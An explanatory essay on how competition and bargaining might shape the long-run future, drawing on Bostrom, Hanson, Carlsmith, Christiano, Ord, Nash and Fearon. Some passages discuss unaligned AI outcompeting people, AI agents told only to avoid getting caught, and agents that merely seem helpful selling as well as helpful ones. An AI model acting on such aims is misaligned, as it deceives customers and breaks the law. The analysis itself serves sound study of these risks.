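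Birth rates can differ by much more than that. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposed all birth control and whose women had nine children on average. If every child survived and stayed in the sect, each generation would be 4.5 times as large as the last, or about 5% growth a year with thirty-year generations. The Hutterites are still a small part of North America's population because they began there with a few hundred people in their colonies, some of their children leave, and their families have since become much smaller.

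The formula treats *d* as constant for centuries, but conversion, taxes, wars and inventions keep changing it. When the advantage varies, the odds depend on its sum over time. A group that gains one point a year for fifty years and then loses one point a year for the next fifty ends up where it began. So we can't use the formula to predict who will win, but it shows how small an advantage would be enough if nothing interrupted it.

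### Why patient savers could own nearly everything

A group can also grow faster by saving more. Suppose two investors earn the same return *r*. Each gets satisfaction from a year's spending equal to the logarithm of the amount spent, and values next year's satisfaction at β times this year's. Such an investor does best by saving a fraction β of their wealth each year and spending the rest, so their wealth is multiplied by β(1 + *r*) each year. If the patient investor has a β of 0.99 and the impatient one has 0.98, the ratio of the patient investor's wealth to the other's is multiplied by 0.99/0.98 each year, which is growth of about 1%, whatever the return. A patient investor who started with 1% of their combined wealth would own half of it after about 450 years and nearly all of it eventually.

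The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) worked out more general conditions for this result in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* People must be able to trade claims on every possible future event, total resources must stay within fixed bounds, and the patient must forecast as accurately as everyone else. Bad forecasts can cancel out patience. Suppose the patient investor thinks that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time, and once a year bets all their savings at fair odds, with 60% on heads and 40% on tails. They would fall behind a rival who knew the true odds by about 2% a year on average, twice what they gain by patience. The result can also fail when people cannot trade claims on some events.

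Governments also tax real fortunes, revolutionaries seize them and heirs spend them. A patient founder needs patient heirs for centuries, and few families have had them. Digital minds that never died or changed their aims would not need heirs, so the result may describe a future economy better than ours.

Market selection would favour people who care about the distant future, whatever they want to do with it. This helps some good values, because a person who cares about people a million years from now as much as about people today will save heavily. But someone who is saving to build the largest monument in the galaxy gains wealth just as fast, and someone who spends half their income feeding hungry people now falls behind both.

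### Races that coordination could stop

In the talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that people often confuse two dangers of competition. One is a race that leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative, as when two countries build large arsenals although both would prefer small ones. The other is a contest that good values lose because of their content. Rivals in a wasteful race all have a reason to stop it if they can trust one another's promises, but the winner of the second kind of contest may be content with the result.

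Carlsmith separates both dangers from the worry that machines will outperform people at work. He thinks that people will eventually be uncompetitive at almost every kind of work. But human values could still direct what happens if capable machines acted on people's behalf. Similarly, when parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' love directs it, and the children benefit. Carlsmith asks whether good values would lose even if they had capable machines working for them.

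His main example of a wasteful race is the settlement of space, which Hanson (1998) modelled in detail in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. In the model, colonists land at a star, build up resources for a while, and then launch "seeds" towards other stars. Hanson assumes that colonists have varied or changeable values and that each colony decides for itself. He also assumes that whoever reaches an unclaimed star first gets it, because nobody could enforce property rights against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

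Let *R* be the resources a colony can devote to seeds, *C* the resources each seed requires, and *A* the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. Each colony then founds *R*/(*CA*) new colonies on average, if it finds the stars unoccupied. Suppose this number is two at the leading edge. A colony could launch sooner, or send its seeds further, but found fewer new colonies. As long as it still founded more than one on average, its line would grow and replace the others at the edge. This continues until each leading colony founds just one new colony on average and can't go faster without its line shrinking. By then the colonies at the front launch huge numbers of seeds, nearly all of which die on the way.

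The original colonists might all have preferred to go slower and use the stars for something else, so they had a reason to agree on a speed limit. But the race also selects among values. After enough generations, the colonists at the front might want speed for its own sake, and then they would have no reason to agree to a limit. Coordination that could have stopped the race at the start may therefore become impossible later. In Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the colonists' character similarly depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

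*Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops and so pass through many generations, which gives selection time to act. Colonists who sent probes directly to very distant places would pass through few. Hanson's model also allows large quiet regions with vast unused resources, because anyone who falls behind hurries to catch up with the front.

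### When good values cannot copy their rivals

People with good values might keep up with their competitors by copying their strategies. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers a contest between people and an unaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with theirs. The assumption is that whatever strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence, which is influence they can decide how to use later.

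Christiano starts with a world in which an unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and people control 99%. He cites the researcher Jessica Taylor's argument that if people split into 99 teams, each with the same resources as the AI and the same skill at gaining influence, all hundred competitors can expect equal shares, so people should keep about 99% of the total. Carlsmith gives the example of a utilitarian competing with an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Both gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they use them at the end.

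However, people would need to understand a strategy before they could copy it. In comments on the essay, Wei Dai objects that they may not understand a subtle plan, and that an AI that respects its users' mistakes could lose to one that does not. Christiano shares part of this worry and thinks people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Christiano and Dai also disagree about what happens if people care less than their rivals about the distant future. Christiano thinks this may give unaligned AI a one-time advantage, and Dai replies that even one such loss could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. If people set aside half of their resources for the present and invest the rest permanently, they lose half their influence only once. But if they spend a larger share than their rivals every year, like the impatient investor, the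 loss keeps growing.

Carlsmith's main counterexample is the "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximiser that reaches a new galaxy wants to keep most of it for paperclips, whereas a locust might burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Someone with good values could copy the locust's strategy, but would then have nothing left to do good with. They also couldn't make a deal with the locust to avoid this waste. A paperclip maximiser would welcome such a deal, but a locust wouldn't consider burning the galaxy a waste.

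Carlsmith admits that he chose this rival from all possible value systems to make the assumption fail, so the example does not show that locusts are likely. He does think that competition favors values like theirs, because agents may gain an advantage by valuing power and growth for their own sake. But there may be no single ranking of competitiveness with locusts at the top. The winner can depend on the environment, as when a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Strategies can also form a cycle, in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, so competition need not settle on any of them.

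Agents with good values may face more ordinary disadvantages. A less scrupulous rival can lie or use methods that cause suffering. It may save the resources that others spend on protecting fragile human bodies or making sure their successors share their values. Some of its ideas may also be easier to spread. But agents with bad values can have commitments that put them at a disadvantage too, and an honest agent may find allies more easily than a known liar.

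Caution is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes for a long reflection, because an agent that stops to ask whether its plans are wrong gives a rival that never asks time to get ahead. If one of two equal powers stands still for a century while it thinks, and the other grows by 2% a year, the second ends up more than seven times as large. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks a race to launch space probes could be an important case of this.

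Recklessness also has disadvantages. If reckless actors suffer the consequences of their own accidents, some will ruin themselves and the cautious may come out ahead. But selection cannot favor caution if one careless actor's accident kills the careful ones too. The same commenter mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process by which someone with few resources might destroy everything.

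### Whether space would favour defence

If attackers needed far more resources than defenders, people with good values could keep their share and use it as they liked. Assadi describes groups that compete hard at first and turn to their own values once they are safe. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk guesses that there is about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, and so estimates that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith is wary of how confidently people make such claims about space warfare.

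Strong defences would protect the stars that people already held, but would not determine who reached unclaimed stars first. Hanson's model leaves out the resources needed to defend a star, and the first colonists to reach one keep it. Colonists in the model still race for unclaimed stars, even though later arrivals can't take stars that are already claimed.

More depends on how much speed the locusts could gain by burning galaxies. Probes could carry instructions to expand at full speed and to create happy lives only when they had nowhere left to go. If those instructions slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind over a journey of 10 billion light years. Chance would matter far more than that delay. But if burning galaxies made the locusts 1% faster, they would finish the same journey 100 million light years ahead.

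The expansion of the universe also limits the contest, because it puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so a small lead can grow only over a limited distance. Locusts are much less worrying if all serious competitors would travel at almost the same speed, but nobody yet knows whether they would. People who followed this plan would also have to spend billions of years putting off what they valued, with enough self-control to remember why they had set out.

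### Wealth without anyone to enjoy it

Competition could eliminate much of what people value even without a race to colonise space. Bostrom imagines that people learn to copy human minds into computers, and that these copies, called uploads, start renting specialised modules instead of using their own skills. An upload might use one module to do its accounts, another to put its thoughts into words, and a third to make its personal decisions. Uploads that kept doing everything themselves would gradually lose to more efficient rivals. The result might be a vast economy of specialised modules, far more capable than ours, in which nothing was conscious.

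In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers stay conscious but give up humour, friendship, art and games because these no longer help them compete. They spend their lives on repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Play and art might survive as signals. A peacock's heavy tail shows that he is fit enough to carry it, and human generosity or wit may similarly advertise qualities that are hard to see directly. Bostrom doubts that this would be enough. Courtship explains many of nature's displays, and minds that reproduced by copying would not need it. Auditors might also inspect a mind directly, just as lenders today check a borrower's bank statements rather than his watch. And a costly signal may have no value in itself. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed for status by publicly destroying much of their own wealth.

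Consciousness may be harder to remove than Bostrom's first scenario suggests. Carlsmith thinks it could come with any mind that can model itself and the world, but he leaves the question open. If it does, even locusts clever enough to build spaceships would be conscious, though not necessarily happy.

Bostrom describes these futures, without predicting either, to challenge the belief that evolution reliably leads to better things because it has already led from microbes to us. Suppose that life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began. Anyone who wondered about evolution would still live on one of the others and see an unbroken record of success. That record is therefore weak evidence of how often evolution goes well, and even weaker evidence of what it will favour next.

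People who valued art and friendship might try to keep their property and let everyone else compete. They could survive this way, but with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. Bostrom thinks even this would be a disaster, because others would take most of the resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. He also doubts that property rights would protect these people. More productive rivals might rob them or persuade governments to favour the rivals' interests. Their descendants might stop sharing their values. And although a million people might want this way of life to continue, each would gain by leaving the others to pay for it.

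He does see a way some of them might survive. Intelligent agents, unlike plants competing for the same ground, can form alliances. If these agents could prove that their loyalty was permanent, a coalition that needed support in a war might promise safety to people with inefficient values and keep that promise after it won.

A single country could not easily solve the problem by protecting art and leisure within its borders, because countries that cared only about output would outgrow it. Bostrom adds that a country that expected to be outgrown might abandon its protections long before it fell behind.

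AI agents could come under similar pressure without anyone copying a human brain. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents only to avoid getting caught. The second company's agents have more options. If those options are profitable and the police are slow, the second company will grow, and others may copy its methods. Customers and courts can push the other way by rewarding honest products and punishing crimes. But customers can reward only what they notice, so an agent that merely seems helpful may sell as well as a helpful one.

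A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that market competition rewards companies for giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve people in proportion to what they can pay. Competition between AI companies might serve human values very well while people had most of the money, and poorly if they lost it.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people might lose both money and political influence without any AI seizing power. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have some reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Machines that did people's work better would weaken that reason. Each employer or government might replace people only to keep up with its rivals. But people who earned less would also have less political influence, and governments that depended on them less would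 have less reason to protect their incomes.

Oil-rich states offer a partial test, because their governments can raise money without taxing most of their people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) found that states more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Governments also support pensioners, who no longer work, though pensioners vote and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves. So people need not lose influence when their labour loses its value, but they would have to rely more on law, ownership and goodwill. In Bostrom's scenarios, people with human values lose out to more efficient minds, whereas the loss Kulveit and colleagues describe could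 happen even if everyone's values stayed the same.

### Why modern societies keep so many uncompetitive practices

Modern societies still have many features that don't help them compete, which we wouldn't expect if competition were this powerful. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi notes that nuclear power is generally safer and that pollution reduces working hours and increases the need for medical care. Constitutions and religions keep features for centuries that give their followers no obvious advantage. Rich people have small families, whereas a man who wanted the most descendants would, as Bostrom observes, donate as much sperm as he could to sperm banks.

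Hanson's explanation is that we live in what he calls the "dream time", a brief and unusual period in which people can ignore competition. As Assadi summarises it, average wealth is far above subsistence and still growing, so people have a surplus to spend on what they value. But fixed resources can probably yield only limited wealth. Once growth stops, the population may keep rising until most people have barely enough to live on, as was normal before the industrial revolution. They would then have little left for practices that did not help them survive.

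Growth seems certain to stop eventually. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years would end up about 10⁸⁶ times as large, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Settling space would not help for long, because even colonists who spread at the speed of light would gain resources much more slowly than a population can grow.

People would not necessarily multiply until they were poor. So far, people in richer countries have tended to have fewer children. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium because our desires evolved before contraception. Given enough time, selection should favour people who want many children or dislike birth control. Uploads could remove the delay by copying themselves in days. But a society could limit reproduction, so the "dream time", the current period of abundance, must end only if nobody can enforce such a limit.

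Assadi also argues that technology has recently changed too fast for selection to take full effect. A practice that gives an advantage in one era may be useless in the next. The arithmetic supports him. If a practice had grown half a percentage point a year faster than its rivals for 250 years, roughly the whole industrial era, its share would have risen from 1% to only about 3.4%. The variety of modern societies is therefore weak evidence that competition has lost its power. If technology eventually stopped changing, the same advantage would have thousands of years to accumulate.

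Selection among digital minds might take effect before technology slows down. If one kind of mind doubled in number every month and its rivals doubled every two months, it would grow from 1% of the population to half in a little over 13 months, as long as there were enough computers to run them all.

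## What a bargain over the long-run future would contain

Rivals who disagree about what is good can sometimes make a deal that each thinks improves the world. Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) names this practice and defines it as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

He imagines two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she worries about farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and thinks that animals don't matter morally. They agree that Victoria will give 1% of her income to poverty charities for as long as Paul eats no meat. Paul puts up with a small inconvenience, and several hundred dollars a year go to a cause he cares about. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. This is bargaining rather than deliberation, because neither friend has changed the other's mind.

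People on opposite sides of an issue can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. The gifts would largely cancel each other out, so they agree to send both to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the two original gifts as worth a net $500 to their own cause, while the deal gives Oxfam $2,000. Each should accept if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as for their own cause.

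### Dividing the galaxies

The most optimistic case for bargaining applies this idea to space. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people have ordinary moral views and would be almost fully satisfied with one galaxy of free, happy and prosperous people, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way, and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy. Both groups get nearly everything they wanted, because the majority had little use for the other galaxies and the utilitarians give up only one out of billions.

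The minority might not need much power to get this deal. A multimillionaire who loves Roman coins can buy most of the surviving coins that show Julius Caesar, because most of their owners would rather have his money. Groups might also want different things from space, such as rocky planets to live on or the most beautiful regions left untouched. Some might want resources soon or close to home, while others don't care when or where they get them. A cautious group could take nearby stars and leave a bolder one the distant galaxies, which aliens might already have settled.

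However, the galaxy example works so well only because the majority doesn't mind what the utilitarians do elsewhere. Moral views are often less tolerant. Someone who thinks it wrong to fill a galaxy with identical blissful minds will probably think it wrong however far away the galaxy is. The majority might then demand large concessions in return for its consent, or refuse altogether. Groups outside the deal might also object. Ord accepts that moral trades can make the world worse by the standards of people who took no part in them, but he expects many trades to please outsiders too.

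### When both sides want everything

The gains from trade can vanish when both sides have values that are linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources would always achieve twice as much good. Suppose one group wants as many happy minds as possible and another wants as many temples as possible. Any galaxy that one group uses is unavailable to the other. They could avoid a war by dividing space equally, but neither would get more than half of what it wanted.

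Two groups with different aims could do better if the same resources served both. Moorhouse and MacAskill call two moral views resource-compatible if some use of the same resources would almost fully satisfy both. They call something that serves both views a hybrid good. For example, a group that cares only about bliss and one that cares mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise.

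Whether a hybrid is worthwhile depends on how much each side loses by it. Suppose that a galaxy of blissful and wise beings is 90% as good by each group's standards as a galaxy designed for that group alone. If the groups divided space evenly, each would achieve 50% of what it could have achieved with all of space. If they filled all of space with the hybrid, each would achieve 90%. But if wisdom interfered with bliss, so that the hybrid was only 40% as good for each group, both would do better by dividing space.

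Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that hybrids would help much when both groups have linear values and very specific ideas about how best to use resources. Groups with similar views may even have less to trade. For example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about nature. Annie could probably make a better deal with Claudia than with Bob, because nobody can worship Annie's god and Bob's in the same act.

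Altruists with linear values might face little competition at first, because few other people today want anything on a cosmic scale. But reflection with superintelligent advisers could give more people linear values. Great wealth could too, and some people might collect galaxies the way others collect paintings. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess very roughly that altruists would be ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist of the relevant kind, altruists would still make up only one in 100 of the people who wanted as much of the universe as possible.

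### How rivals would divide what they both want

Even when a deal would benefit both sides, they may disagree about which deal to make. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for predicting which one they will choose. He starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they make no deal. He assumes that the parties are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences.

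*The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi et al., 1994) lists the four conditions that Nash placed on a bargaining solution. It must not depend on the units in which we measure each party's satisfaction. No other available deal may be better for both parties. If the parties lose options they would not have chosen anyway, their choice must stay the same. If their situations are symmetrical, they must do equally well. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point.

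Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. By Bill's valuation, he gives up 8 units of satisfaction and receives 20, a gain of 12. By Jack's valuation, he gives up 4 and receives 9, a gain of 5. The product of their gains is 60, and no other exchange of their goods has a higher one. Bill's gain can't be compared with Jack's, because the units for each of them are arbitrary.

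Now suppose that A and B are dividing a resource of size 1, such as all the galaxies within reach. Both have linear values, and they want the resource for incompatible purposes. If they reach no deal, A ends up with *a* and B with *b*, and their conflict wastes the rest. If A gets a share *x* under a deal, B gets 1 − *x*, and Nash's rule chooses the *x* that maximises

(*x* − *a*)(1 − *x* − *b*)

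The two gains add up to 1 − *a* − *b*, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. So each party gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal saves from waste. A's share is *x* = (1 + *a* − *b*)/2.

| Situation | A without a deal | B without a deal | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal strength | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
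| A would do better in a conflict | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A commits to a threat | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Both commit to threats | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A can improve its share by threatening to make disagreement worse for both sides. A and B would each get 0.3 without a deal, so at first they divide the resource equally. Then A commits itself to attacking if B refuses its terms. The attack would leave A with 0.2 and B with nothing, so it would hurt B more than A. A now gets 0.6, and B accepts 0.4 because it is better than nothing.

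This goes beyond Nash's original model, in which neither party can affect the other's wellbeing without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to threats. In the seminar by Kuhn and colleagues, the economist John Harsanyi explains that the extended theory assumes players can make both enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. A's share depends only on *a* − *b*, so A wants a threat that makes this difference as large as possible, and B wants one that makes it as small as possible. Their interests are therefore directly opposed when they choose threats, even though both gain from the deal that follows. If each can threaten the other with total ruin, they again get equal shares, but a failed negotiation now destroys everything instead of 40% of it.

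Other theories of bargaining start from different conditions, but Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, show that all the major theories that allow for threats give the same result in the simple case where two fully informed players can transfer satisfaction between them, as they can with money.

The formula's result doesn't depend on whether A's aims are good. A would get 0.6 whether it wanted to cure diseases or build monuments to itself. Even an unanswerable argument from B against the monuments would affect the result only if it changed what one of them wanted or could do to the other. Greater military strength or capacity for harm would affect the result directly.

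Power matters less when the parties' aims conflict less. In the galaxy example, even a very strong majority has little reason to demand more than the Milky Way, because it has no use for the rest. But a party that wants something from its rival might misrepresent its plans. Victoria has to trust that Paul would not have given up meat anyway. A party that learned its rival loved a certain group of stars could claim that it had always planned to dismantle them, and ask for something in return for leaving them alone.

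People might even start doing harm so that others will pay them to stop. Ord gives the example of someone who takes up eating meat for this reason. He thinks such behaviour would reduce the gains from moral trade but would not make trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers they believed did more harm than good. This is a good reply when the buyer can walk away, but it is much weaker against a power that has already committed itself to doing harm unless somebody pays.

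### Those who have no seat

Nash's rule counts only the satisfaction of the parties to the bargain. The product it maximizes leaves out animals, people who don't exist yet and digital minds without power of their own, however much the bargain affects them. The animals Paul would have eaten benefit from his deal with Victoria, but only because Victoria cares about them and has money that Paul wants to direct.

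Suppose that B owns a large population of digital workers and could give them good lives by using 2% of all resources. A cares about the workers and would give B up to 5% to do this. The two powers make a deal, and if they divide the gain equally, A gives B 3.5%. If A cared less and would give at most 1%, there would be no deal, even though the workers' suffering without one would be just as bad. Their treatment therefore depends on how much B asks for and how much A will give.

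Such deals could still do a lot of good. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if improving digital minds' lives takes few resources, a minority who care about them could bargain for large improvements even if most people are indifferent. The same might be true of animals, since many people would find it easier to give up meat than a tenth of their income. But B could exploit A's concern by threatening to treat its workers even worse, and could demand far more from A than B would give up by treating them well.

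Digital workers might eventually win a place in the negotiations by withholding their labour, unless their designers had made them enjoy servitude. Today's powers could appoint guardians to vote on behalf of people not yet born, but they would do so only if some of those powers already cared enough to insist on it.

### What threats could cost

If Alice doesn't care about animals and Bob cares a lot, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. If Bob gives in, Alice spends the resources on things he considers worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob would probably think the world would be better if Alice had never existed, whereas Victoria and Paul are each glad the other exists. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and so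 could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

Threats could ruin an otherwise excellent future if people carry them out. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) illustrates this with a world that uses 1% of its resources to carry out threats. If harm counts as much as an equal amount of good, the world's total value is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. If harm counts 100 times as much, the total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the world is worse than an empty one.

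MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering should count about four to ten times as much as happiness. Even at ten times, spending 1% of resources on threats would reduce the total only from 1 to 0.89, and the share would have to reach about 9% to cancel out all the good. That loss is much smaller than in his example, but the calculation assumes that the same resources produce equal amounts of suffering and happiness. His estimate covers only how much suffering matters. If the same resources could produce ten times as much suffering as happiness, a weight of ten would again make each unit of resources spent on harm count a hundredfold.

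In Nash's idealised world nobody would need to carry out a threat, because each party would know what the other would do and they would settle in advance. Real threats fail when someone wrongly suspects a bluff, and they can also fail when both sides commit too early. If A has irrevocably promised to attack unless B gives in, and B has irrevocably promised never to give in, A attacks and ends up with 0.2 while B gets nothing. B can avoid this if A sees B's commitment before making its own, because threatening would then only make A worse off.

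The researcher Tobias Baumann has proposed another defence, which he calls a surrogate goal. Bob would make himself object to something harmless, such as the creation of a particular meaningless pattern, as strongly as he objects to harming animals. Alice could then threaten to create the pattern instead of threatening to hurt animals, and nothing terrible would happen if she carried out her threat. But this protects animals only if Alice believes that Bob's new concern is real and finds it at least as useful a target as the old one.

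Laws could also forbid extortion, as most legal systems do today. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that all the parties would accept a law that reliably prevented destructive threats, or that such a law would last. It would also be hard to write, because it must distinguish a threat to cause harm from an ordinary refusal to help.

How much this matters depends on which moral view is correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best future that humanity could realistically achieve. They ask how likely compromise is to produce such a future if people spend a small but meaningful share of resources on carrying out threats.

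| If the correct moral view holds that... | A mostly great future is... |
|---|---|
| value has an upper limit, goods and bads count together, and bads don't weigh much more than goods | likely |
| value has an upper limit, goods and bads count together, and bads weigh much more than goods | unlikely |
| goods have an upper limit, and bads count separately | unlikely, and the total may be zero or negative |
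| value has no upper limit, and bads don't weigh much more than goods | uncertain, and unlikely unless others' aims are unusually compatible |
| value has no upper limit, and bads weigh much more than goods | unlikely |

When value has an upper limit, additional resources eventually add almost nothing, so even a modest share of the universe may be enough to get close to that limit. A huge civilisation can offset some suffering with more happiness if goods and bads count together, but not if they count separately, because the goods have already reached their limit and the suffering remains. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a large civilisation to reach the limit on bads too, if there is one. That is a strong assumption, because the result would differ if the limit on bads were much higher than the limit on goods, and rare threats might not cause enough harm to approach either.

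Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if people could prevent destructive threats, compromise would fall short only on views that are linear in resources. Because they are uncertain which view is right, they conclude that preventing such threats is very valuable, even if it takes a lot of resources. They also conclude that people should give at least a small share of resources to every easily satisfied view, because the other views would lose so little.

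### Who bargains, and under what rules

A bargain can advance a moral view only if someone with power holds that view. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the correct view, and chance determines who gets power. If ten people share control of the world, the probability that at least one has the correct view is about 1%. With 1,000 people it is about 63%, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100%. People who gain great power are not a random sample, so these figures could be too high or too low, but they show why Moorhouse and MacAskill count concentrated power as a major obstacle to a good compromise. Dispersing power also has a drawback, because more parties can then make threats.

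Even a large and diverse group can use a procedure that prevents trade. Under simple majority rule, 51% of people could ban something they mildly dislike and the other 49% value more than anything else. MacAskill compares this with the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Most people place little value on these drugs, while a minority values them highly, and he says they are arguably not very harmful to society. A similar ban on some unfamiliar kind of mind or experience could rule out most of the future's value by the minority's standards.

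Minorities do better when they can exchange influence over issues they care little about for influence over those they care about most. For example, a senator with the deciding vote may support several government bills in return for one favoured policy. Ord describes how American voters tried something similar in 2000 and 2004. Supporters of Ralph Nader in swing states used websites to find supporters of the Democratic candidate in safe states, and they agreed to vote for each other's first choice. Several sites closed because their owners feared prosecution, although a federal appeals court later ruled in favour of such swaps. In 2012 the site Repledge planned to match Republican donations with Democratic ones and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before anyone could trade. People may therefore fail to make valuable trades because the rules are unclear, even when they can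 easily find partners.

### Why the date matters

The same procedure could produce very different bargains at different dates. Today most people want a comfortable life much more than they want distant galaxies, so someone might sell a claim to a galaxy for the price of a house. Once that person had every comfort, they might want galaxies too and refuse that price.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that both parties get nothing without a deal and that A still has linear values, but B's satisfaction is now the square root of its share, so each addition pleases B less than the last. Nash's rule then gives A two-thirds of the resource and B one-third. A gets about 67% of the satisfaction it would get from owning everything, and B gets about 58%. If they bargain only after B has come to value resources linearly, they will divide the resource equally and get 50% each. Altruists with linear values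 would therefore do better to bargain early, while other people's wants are still easy to satisfy.

An early bargain could also be fairer. MacAskill observes that nobody yet knows what they would value after long reflection. A government that doesn't know whether it will end up in the minority has a selfish reason to agree to rules that treat minorities well. Once each side knows what it values, it may accept only rules that favour its own view.

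On the other hand, the people who made an early bargain would have had less time to correct their mistakes, and most digital minds would not yet exist to object. The parties might also disagree about when to bargain. If A expects that in ten years it would get 0.4 without a deal and B would get only 0.2, A can expect 0.6 from a bargain made then, instead of 0.5 from one made now. A would therefore have reason to delay, while B would want to sign immediately.

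### Protection against one group's moral error

The best argument for a bargain may be that any single group could be wrong. Suppose there are ten groups of equal size, exactly one has the correct moral view, and nobody knows which. If one group takes control at random, there is a 10% chance that the group with the correct view will decide everything, whereas dividing the universe equally guarantees that group control of a tenth of it.

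Whether dividing the universe among ten groups is better than giving all of it to one chosen at random depends partly on how value scales with resources. If value is linear in resources, and what the other groups do has no value, both arrangements achieve 10% of the possible value on average, though the bargain removes both the risk of getting nothing and the chance of getting everything. If most of the value comes from the first few galaxies, the bargain is much better. A tenth of the universe might then achieve 80% of what is possible, and each group would get this for certain instead of a one-in-ten chance of 100%. Hybrid goods and other trades could improve the result further, while threats could make it worse than rule by a randomly chosen group.

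Moorhouse and MacAskill see more promise in partial agreement on the correct view, followed by trade, than in nearly everyone coming to hold that view. According to Forethought, MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. Considerations like these raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it slightly to between 5% and 10%. These are personal judgments, and even on the highest estimate, most of the possible value would probably go unrealised.

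All the parties could also be morally mistaken. Ord answers that if there are moral facts, people's views probably cluster near them, so trades that improve the world by many people's standards will usually improve it in fact. If our views pointed systematically away from the truth, moral education and strength of will would also make things worse, so the problem would not be specific to trade. His reply is convincing where at least one party already objects to the error. It is less reassuring about digital minds, because every party might profit from their work and none might yet believe that such minds can suffer.

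## Why rivals' agreements need binding commitments

Victoria's trade with Paul depends on trust. She can't watch every meal he eats, but if she finds out he has cheated, she can stop giving to his charities and will have lost little. Powers that divided the long-run future would take a much greater risk, because one that broke its promise might become too strong for the others to punish. Nash's later theory avoids this problem by assuming that agreements can be enforced, but rival states have no court or police force above them, and they have often gone to war over things they could have divided.

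### Why rational rivals fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues that war is puzzling even when leaders expect to gain from it, because both sides would have done better to accept the eventual settlement beforehand and save the lives and money.

Suppose A and B both claim a territory worth 1. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting, whoever wins. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both therefore prefer a deal to war if it gives A more than 0.5 and leaves B more than 0.3, so A's share must be between 0.5 and 0.7. In general, if A would win with probability *p* and the two sides' losses from fighting would be *c*A and *c*B, this bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B. Its width is the sum of those losses, so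 a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

This result assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake and that they can divide what they want. Some things are hard to divide, such as the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War when France and Prussia quarreled over which prince should take it. But rivals can usually add money or a concession on another issue, or draw lots, as Mafia families have done for construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that both sides would always prefer a lottery with the same odds as the war, because it would spare them the damage of fighting, but they don't hold one because the loser might fight anyway.

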